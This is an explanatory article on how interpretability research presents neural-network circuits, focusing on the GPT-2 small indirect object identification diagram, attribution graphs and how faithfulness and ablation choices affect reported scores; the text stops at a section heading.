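# How published papers present neural network circuits: schematic diagrams, interactive articles and attribution graphs

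## What a circuit explanation is and what its presentation must decide

A circuit explanation describes how part of a trained neural network produces a particular behaviour. It covers which components are involved, which of them act on which others, and what each contributes. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output. Even a small network has far more components than anyone can read about, so researchers who publish a circuit must choose what to show.

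The best-known presentations take one of three forms. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of interactive articles in the online journal Distill about the insides of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a static diagram to show how GPT-2 small, a language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence, a task called indirect object identification. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps a language model takes on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

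### The parts of a transformer

The language models in these papers are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Each layer in turn adds to these numbers, and a final step converts the result into logits.

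The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The components that do this are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, computing separately how much weight to give each position and what to carry over from it. An MLP layer works within a single position and consists of neurons, simple units that each output one number.

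Since outputs add up and stay in the stream, a component in the second layer can affect one in the eleventh directly. That makes for a lot of connections. GPT-2 small, tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and *MechRL* (2026) puts the number of connections between them at roughly 32,000. (A head has three separate inputs, so one pair of components can have several connections.)

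### What counts as a node

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behaviour. The model's whole computation can be represented as a graph, and the circuit is a small subgraph of it. Each node is a component, and each edge is a connection through which one component affects another. What counts as a node varies between papers.

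Olah and colleagues built their circuits from features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, though in *Zoom In* it is often one neuron, such as one that responds to curves of a certain orientation. The edges are the network's own weights. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single edge between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

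Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, a coarser unit, as nodes. Heads are few and easy to list, but Ameisen and colleagues object that such large components perform many unrelated functions across different texts. They instead trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original in a more readable form, and used its learned features as nodes.

Researchers disagree about whether learned features are worth the extra effort. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the parents") in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Reading an MLP layer's activity before its last matrix multiplication gave circuits about 100 times smaller than reading it afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues had found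 that learned features beat neurons on all their measures, which included automated scores for how easy a unit is to interpret. Both results can be right, because Arora and colleagues measured how few units suffice, and even a small set of neurons can be hard to interpret.

### One prompt, many prompts or all inputs

A circuit also has a scope, the range of inputs it covers. The weights in a Distill circuit are the same for every image. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences generated from 15 templates. An attribution graph covers one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates research on the language-model circuits behind a whole capability from research on those behind one query.

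Averages can hide differences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a standard circuit-finding method on an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. On their scale, 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component knocked out. The circuit found on the mix scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, while circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60.

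Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks differently. A diagram of the mixed circuit would show one mechanism where there are two, and the circuit's score would not reveal the error. Something similar seems to happen within single tasks. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed, for instance, in active or passive wording. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs.

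Studying a single prompt avoids the averaging but reveals little about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. In language models, however, weights that hold for all inputs include connections, some of them strong, that have no effect in practice because the features they link are never active together.

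### Five reductions between model and reader

To present a circuit, authors decompose the model into units, select the units that matter, group them, draw the result and describe it in words. Some papers skip steps, but papers that use attribution graphs take all five and openly acknowledge the drawbacks.

Decomposition loses whatever the chosen units fail to capture. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the original's top prediction on half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret what these nodes contain. Decomposition can also leave out a whole kind of cause. Attribution graphs, for example, don't explain why attention heads read from particular positions, so on a multiple-choice question the graph can trace the answer "B" back to the text around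 option B without showing how the model identified B as correct.

Selection removes weak influences. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The smaller graph can be worth that loss, but the weak influences may matter in combination, and a reader who sees only the smaller graph cannot check whether they do.

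Grouping features hides the differences between them. In one example, the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The authors put them in one box, a supernode, because only the initial D matters for the acronym. They grouped features by hand and say that this likely loses information.

The drawing then shows less than the selected graph. Ameisen and colleagues often left out parts they considered necessary but "boring", such as features marking a prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining diagram accounts for. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

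Describing a feature also risks getting it wrong. Working only from example texts, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 in the ones places of two addends for one that detects sums ending in 5. They caught the mistake because they could run every two-digit addition. Researchers can't test every case for features related to, say, refusing a request.

### Compression and faithfulness

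Compression is how much smaller the presented explanation is than the computation it represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats interpretability in general as this kind of compression, where an explanation is a simpler substitute model that is useful for answering a chosen set of questions about the original.

How much smaller a circuit is than the full model depends on what one counts. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but their paper reports the circuit's share of the pairs of a head and a token position, which is only 1.1%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. They distrust the number of entities because it counts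 a complicated entity the same as a simple one. For example, a supernode containing twenty features counts as one box. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by adding the complexity of interpreting the parts to the complexity of describing the structure, so a diagram with fewer boxes is no simpler if each box takes correspondingly longer to explain.

Faithfulness is how closely the presented circuit matches what the model does, and a claim of faithfulness means little unless the measure is named. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with an average and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. This measure compares only outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which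 also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activity at each layer.

An explanation that presents less than the entire model has to trade off faithfulness against simplicity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports a proposal to judge explanations across the full range of this tradeoff. For circuits, this would mean publishing the same diagram at several sizes, with a score for each.

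### A picture that works with a route missing

An invented six-node network shows how far matching outputs can mislead. The input X is either 0 or 1. X passes its value to A1 and B1, then A1 passes it to A2 and B1 passes it to B2. The output Y is 1 if at least one of A2 and B2 is 1.

Suppose a researcher publishes a diagram with only X, A1, A2 and Y. To test it she holds B1 and B2 at 0 and tries both possible inputs. The output is right each time. Her diagram leaves out a third of the nodes and half of the edges, and by the output measure its faithfulness is perfect. A diagram with only the B route would do exactly as well. The differences appear once she switches something off. With X at 1, the values of Y are:

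| Intervention | Full network | Diagram with route A only | Diagram with route B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 and B1 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who relied on the route A diagram to disable the behaviour would switch off A1 and find that nothing had changed.

Drawing both routes helps, but boxes and arrows alone don't show how Y combines them. If Y used "and" instead of "or", requiring both A2 and B2 to be 1, the network would give the same outputs for both inputs and its diagram would look identical. Readers can learn which rule applies only from a label on Y or a sentence in the text. An intervention can distinguish the two rules, because with A1 held at 0 and X at 1, Y stays at 1 under "or" and drops to 0 under "and".

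Wang and colleagues use a similar two-route example to motivate tests that remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model. The problem also occurs in trained networks. In small networks that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that each reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such results in part to overdetermination, where any one of several mechanisms is sufficient, and recommends more targeted interventions.

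Authors who know of a second route still have to decide where to describe it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and report that a two-step route through Texas coexists with a shortcut. Olah and colleagues built their account of how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads around two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They mention only in an aside that more direct pathways bypass both.

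## Drawing a circuit as a static diagram: the indirect object identification figure

Wang and colleagues included parallel routes in their drawing of the indirect object identification circuit. The figure shows two ways of detecting a repeated name and has a separate box for attention heads that matter mostly when other heads fail. Researchers have since studied the task so often that Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, call it a "model organism" for circuit-tracing studies.

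### The task and a three-step algorithm

A typical prompt starts with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). John is the subject. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, a model can predict the right name by picking the one that isn't repeated, without working out who gives what to whom.

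Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects. Every filler word is one token long, so within a template the same role always falls at the same position. Some sentences mention the indirect object first, and others mention the subject first. The researchers measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference for GPT-2 small is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the wrong name the higher probability in only 0.7% of sentences.

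But the average probability of the right name is 0.49, because many other words could follow "to". So the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

The authors summarise the mechanism in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

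These three steps greatly simplify a circuit of 26 heads, and they can't fully explain one of the experiments in "Interpretability in the Wild". The experiment added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of John, so that both names occurred twice and step 2 would remove both. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John instead. The paper presents this as a use for the circuit, because knowing the circuit suggested the attack, but acknowledges that someone could have found the attack without it. The three steps don't explain how the model still preferred the right name in the other 77% of cases.

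### How to read the figure

The tokens of the sentence run down the left side of the figure. The line to the right of each token represents the residual stream at that position, with later layers further to the right. The figure labels five positions: IO is "Mary", S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is the word after it ("went"), S2 is the second "John", and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

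Each box represents a class of heads with a similar role. The numbers inside identify the heads, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

The figure has separate arrows for queries, keys/values and outputs. A head computes a query at the position where it is working, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values after one more matrix multiplication. Query and output arrows therefore link a box to the position where its heads work, and key/value arrows link it to the position they read from. For example, a key/value arrow from S2 to a box at END means that the heads in that box read information from the second "John" while the model processes the final "to".

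Box by box, the circuit contains these heads:

| Class | Works at | Mainly attends to | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
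| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

These add up to 26, but the main text describes only 23 heads because it includes only two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. An appendix describes the other three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) as "fuzzy" members of their classes because they spread their attention over more tokens.

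The total number of heads also differs between versions. The November 2022 preprint has 26, but the abstract on the website of ICLR 2023, which published the paper, has 28 in the same seven classes. Wang and colleagues also gave 28 in their NeurIPS 2022 abstract. Neither abstract names the heads. The 28 may be an older count, since authors submit abstracts months before a conference.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 heads in six classes for the same task and model. These are the 26 heads minus the eight backup heads.

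### One sentence through seven classes of heads

In the first relevant step, the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, attend from "went" to the preceding token, "John", and write information about it into the residual stream at "went". This information has no obvious use until the model reaches the second "John".

At the second "John", two classes of attention heads detect the repetition. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", because the information that the previous token heads wrote there matches the current token. Both classes add a signal about the position of the first "John" to the residual stream at the second. The three fuzzy heads seem to strengthen this signal.

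At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and carry the signal to the end of the sentence. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary".

The negative name movers, one of two further classes of heads, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which pushes the output away from the right answer. Knocking out both of these heads raises the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

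Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because several kinds of heads compensated. The negative name movers suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them, 10.7, even began to promote it. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly. Wang and colleagues kept as backup name movers the eight remaining heads that had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. They suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the compensation, but they did not test this.

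### How path patching supplied the arrows

Franco and Crovella point out that drawing an arrow wherever a later head can read something an earlier head writes would connect almost everything. Most earlier heads write at least a little into the part of the residual stream that any given later head uses, so researchers have to find out which of these contributions matter.

Wang and colleagues did so with path patching, an intervention that measures the direct effect of one head on a chosen input of later heads, or on the final output. Suppose they want to know whether head 8.6 affects the queries of the name movers:

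1. They run the model on the original sentence and on a second sentence with three different names, so that no name repeats. They store the output of every head in both runs.
2. They run the original sentence again and hold every head at its original output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the second sentence. They record what the name movers' queries would now be.
3. They run the original sentence once more, insert only the recorded queries, and let everything downstream run normally. The change in the logit difference is the measured effect of that path.

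"Interpretability in the Wild" averages the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route that passes through a third head. The MLP layers and the layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it) still recompute their outputs. "Direct" therefore means "through no other attention head", and a single arrow in the figure may represent a route through several MLP layers.

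"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit backwards from the output. Path patching to the final residual stream identifies the name movers and the negative name movers. To explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", the paper looks for heads that affect their queries and finds the four S-inhibition heads. It then traces the inputs to the S-inhibition heads. The values matter most, and four heads affect them: 0.1 and 3.0, which attend to the first "John", and 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to "went". If 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, previous token heads should feed their keys at "went". Path patching to those keys identifies 2.2 and 4.11.

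In this last step, a guess about a head's role guided the search. The authors looked at the keys because they already had induction in mind. They also tried the induction heads' queries, where another known version of the mechanism would have shown up, and found no significant effect.

The figure uses the same kind of arrow for keys and values, so two different findings look the same. The previous token heads affect where the induction heads attend, through their keys, while the duplicate token heads mainly affect the information the S-inhibition heads move, through their values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also appear to influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, but that influence partly counteracts their effect through the values. Only the paper's text and appendices distinguish these effects.

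### What the boxes and arrows leave out

The largest omission is the MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP layer, the logit difference changed sign, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Knocking out all the other MLP layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. An appendix reports these results, which show that the MLP layers matter but not what they do. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of the layer norms only in a list of things they don't understand.

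Concentrating on heads made sense because only heads move information between positions, and the task depends on such movement. But the choice might not suit other models. Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists a suggestion from Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, to study the task in GPT-Neo, which is the same size but solves it through a composition of MLPs. A diagram of heads alone would leave out most of that mechanism.

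The figure also gives no effect sizes. The paper reports them separately, in charts for each round of path patching and an appendix table for individual heads. Effects vary widely between heads. Restoring head 5.5 to a partly disabled circuit raised the logit difference by 1.15, while restoring head 9.0 raised it by 0.04. This comparison is rough because the other missing heads were different in each case. The arrows also don't show how the duplicate token and induction routes combine.

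Heads that share a box can behave differently, most clearly the eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues examined what these heads did before the name movers were knocked out. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resembled name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the second. Their common feature is that they had an effect after the knockout.

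The main text reports this variety, and an appendix plots four examples, but the authors say they did not study it thoroughly. Haklay and colleagues propose checking such descriptions by functional interchangeability, which is roughly whether one component can do another's job, instead of relying on experts' labels. The backup box looks doubtful by that standard.

#### Two signals in one arrow

The arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries carries two signals. One contains the name to avoid ("John") and the other contains the position to avoid (that of the first "John"). Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences. Using other names in the same pattern scrambles the name signal and keeps the position signal. Swapping the two names in the first clause inverts the position signal and keeps the name signal.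 Further combinations gave six cases, with these logit differences:

| Name signal | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". Inverting the position signal alone is enough to cause this, but inverting the name signal alone is not. The paper fits the six numbers with the sum 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and *name* is 0 when the name signal is random. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, so the two effects are roughly additive, and the position signal's effect is more than twice as large.

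The text gives the details of this split that the figure omits, but not the exact form of the position signal. Taking the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with longer openings hardly changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of John, not their absolute positions. Variengien, a co-author, later described the signal in an online discussion as a relative pointer from the second mention to the first, and added that the evidence was "quite small".

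Franco and Crovella went further into what passes between heads. The match between a query and a key depends on a matrix, which they split into 64 independent parts. For a given pair of tokens, 20 or fewer of these parts usually account for the match, and often just two or three do. They then checked which earlier heads write into those few parts. This needs only one run of the model per sentence and no second sentence for comparison. On 256 sentences from the same 15 templates, they found considerable detail that earlier studies had lacked, including redundant paths. The arrows in the original figure are therefore a selection even among the connections between heads, and its text could not have supplied the rest. (Franco and Crovella left out MLP layers too.)

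#### Why the S-inhibition heads look at the second "John"

On average, the S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an attention weight of 0.51 from the final "to". The whole circuit depends on this attention because it carries the position signal to the end of the sentence. "Interpretability in the Wild" does not identify what makes these heads attend there. Path patching showed no head with a significant direct effect on their queries, but it showed some effects on their keys, including effects from the fuzzy heads, which the paper suggests amplify the position signal.

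The figure draws the S-inhibition heads' attention like any other head's, so nothing marks this link as unexplained. The authors acknowledge in the text that they can't explain it. This gap matters for the sentences with both names repeated, where the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". A reader trying to predict the model's answer there would need to know how these heads divide their attention, which neither the figure nor the text explains.

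### What a role name stands for

The figure explains its boxes largely through their names. "Name mover", for example, summarizes several findings: these heads have a large direct effect on the output, they attend to "Mary", they copy names, and the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write it. The label is a convenient reminder for readers who have seen that evidence, but those who go straight to the figure get the conclusion without it.

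The names also describe different kinds of things. "Previous token" and "duplicate token" describe where a head attends, while "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads. "Backup" describes what happens after a knockout, which never occurs in ordinary use.

The name "induction head" is correct here but can mislead. Researchers had defined an induction head by what it does when a pattern repeats. After the sequence A, B, A, it attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Wang and colleagues found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 fit this definition when tested on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Both were among the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting it.

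In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a position signal. The label in the box doesn't show this, and anyone who knows the term would expect induction heads to promote "went" after the second "John". "Interpretability in the Wild" tested for the position signal by replacing the output of the induction and duplicate token heads together. When the replacement output came from sentences where the positions differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when the S-inhibition heads themselves were patched. When it came from sentences with different names at the same positions, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much. The paper states that the induction heads perform a different function here from the one in their original description, and that it did not investigate how the mechanism works.

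A diagram can also make a weakly supported name look as certain as a well-supported one. In GPT-2 small, the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest of all heads for attending to the previous token, even on random text. Other researchers studying the same task gave the same label to head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small language model. When Haklay and colleagues tested that head on 150 examples of varied text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. They argue that when a head shows a pattern on only some inputs, assigning it a single function becomes ambiguous.

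Some of the heads' names turned out to be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined a task in which the model reads about several coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as for indirect object identification. Making inactive parts of the circuit act more as they do when the model chooses names raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads that move names can evidently move colour words too, and the paper calls them simply "mover heads".

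The description of the negative name movers needed a bigger correction. On the original task, these heads look like a defect because they make the right answer less likely. Nanda collected open questions from the authors, including what these heads do on other text and whether they ever help. *Copy Suppression* (2023) answered this by studying GPT-2 small on ordinary text. When earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared before in the text, these heads make the model less likely to repeat it. This accounts for most of their behaviour and improves the model's predictions overall.

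## Measuring how well a drawn circuit matches the model

Wang and colleagues tested how well their circuit matches GPT-2 small by measuring its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit did well on most of the tests but failed the hardest one, and a circuit half its size scored better on the main measure.

### The three criteria

All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference when only the attention heads in circuit C run normally. Every other head outputs its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This average preserves what those sentences share, such as a name coming next, but removes information about which name occurs twice. The MLP layers also run normally. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

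Faithfulness is the gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

Knockout completeness means that the circuit and the model stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Here C ∖ K is the circuit without the heads in K. The test catches the missing route in the six-node network described earlier. If C contains only route A and K is A1, the circuit stops working while the full network carries on through route B. (Attribution graphs have a "graph completeness score", which measures something else.)

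A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and each class of heads in turn, and every incompleteness score was small. They then searched for sets with high scores, starting from an empty K and repeatedly drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding the one with the largest effect. This greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A high score is bad here, and the match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed classes, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what their circuit was missing.

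Minimality means that every head in the circuit contributes something. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads for which this score is high:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The duplicate token head 0.1 had the highest score of any head. The circuit's logit difference was 1.90 with the other two duplicate token heads knocked out and 0.60 with head 0.1 knocked out as well, so its score is 1.30, or 37% of 3.56. The backup name movers 9.0 and 11.9 had the lowest scores, each 0.04, or about 1%.

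This test is lenient because the authors may choose a different K for each head and need only one that works. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already knocked out, knocking out the third, 9.6, *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, presumably because other heads compensated. Head 9.6 passes, but anyone who saw only its score would assume it was helping. The result also depends on how finely the circuit is divided into nodes. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit can fail the minimality test and then pass it once someone splits its nodes into smaller ones, which is the opposite of what one would want.

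### How a smaller circuit got a better score

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a "naive" circuit. It has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It leaves out the negative name movers, all the backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads.

| Test | 13-head circuit | 26-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the full model | 0.1 | 0.46 |
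| Incompleteness, random sets and whole classes | Large | Small |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Large | Large (up to 3.09) |

The naive circuit scores clearly better on the main metric, but unlike the full model, it has no backup heads to take over when the name movers are removed.

The naive circuit's small gap probably comes from errors that cancel. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, to 4.07 for the 26-head circuit, while leaving out helpful heads lowers it. With the negative heads already out, knocking out the fuzzy induction head 5.9 reduced the difference from 4.07 to 3.33. A circuit that omits both kinds of heads can therefore end up close to 3.56 without resembling the model more closely.

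This measure of faithfulness compares two averages, so a head that works against the right answer makes the average worse even when it is part of the mechanism. Authors who wanted the best score would therefore have a reason to delete the negative name movers, which are some of the most surprising heads in the figure.

The 26-head circuit is more complete than the naive circuit only under the easier knockouts. Under greedy search, both had similarly large incompleteness scores. The paper shows this well in a plot where each point is one set K, with the circuit's logit difference on one axis and the model's on the other, so points far from the diagonal are failures. Such a plot takes up little space next to a schematic, and readers would have seen the naive circuit's problems in it at once.

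### How the knockout method changed the score

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers did the knockouts, which many papers call ablations. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the indirect object identification circuit, varying one choice at a time.

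The most important choice for a drawing is whether to knock out heads or connections. Wang and colleagues knocked out heads, so their familiar 87% is a score for the list of heads rather than the arrows. Their method left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including direct ones from the previous token heads to the name movers, for which the figure has no arrow. When Miller and colleagues knocked out every connection outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, according to their blog post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. This means the circuit as drawn favors the right name about one and a half times as strongly as the model does, which is a considerably worse match than 87%.

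Arrows (edges) are also harder to rediscover than boxes (nodes). In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) automatically searched GPT-2 small for whole paths from input to output. They recovered 97.5% of the original circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges, a gap they attribute to there being many more possible edges than nodes.

The other choices mattered as well:

- Replacing a head's output with its output on a single other sentence (resampling), in place of an average, gave lower scores.
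- Knocking out heads at every token position, including the positions where the circuit uses them, gave lower scores too.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score. About four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87%.
- Sentences that mention the subject first scored higher than sentences that mention the indirect object first.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

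An average can also hide mismatches, as in the invented example, where the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. On the real sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were above 10,000%. The percentage becomes very large when the model hardly prefers either name. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit and its model differ most. The indirect object identification circuit failed to behave like GPT-2 small even on ordinary sentences from the original task.

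In one case, the knockout method made the difference between a working circuit and a useless one. A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays did well when averages replaced everything outside it. With resampling, its accuracy fell to zero. The replacement activity came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so it actively pushed the model towards a wrong answer. (The circuit's discoverers had only wanted to locate where recall happens, so this doesn't refute them.)

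Miller and colleagues argue that the knockout method partly defines the task, so no single method is right for every circuit. If the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, they recommend replacing outputs with zeros, because averages over other sentences with names would supply that decision without the circuit having to compute it. If the circuit should cover only the choice between names, averages are suitable.

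Miller and colleagues demonstrated the point on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One of its edges carries only token positions. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, but resampling it (replacing its value with the one from another input) doesn't, because positions are the same in every input. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and then searched with resampling, so their automated methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and made every method work on edges, all three found it perfectly.

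### Whether a circuit holds for other sentences

A circuit can also match the model on the sentences a paper uses but fail on slightly different ones. Rai and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing 136 pairs of task variants from four tasks and three models. Some variants differed in wording, others in complexity (three people instead of two, for example) or subject matter. For each variant, they ran an automated search on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on held-out prompts from the other variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation could explain.

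| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Results were poor for indirect object identification, where none of the seven pairs worked in both directions in GPT-2 small. An automated search found these circuits, so the result doesn't directly test the 26-head diagram, but it's a good reason not to assume the diagram applies beyond its 15 templates.

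In most pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts. Either one circuit contains the other's mechanism plus something extra, or the two mechanisms partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Comparing the two diagrams by eye might not have revealed this drop, because even circuits that failed in both directions shared many edges. Their median overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for circuits that worked in both directions.

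Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before searching for circuits. A published figure would then contain several smaller diagrams, each covering one group of prompts.

### Both inputs, either input or a sum
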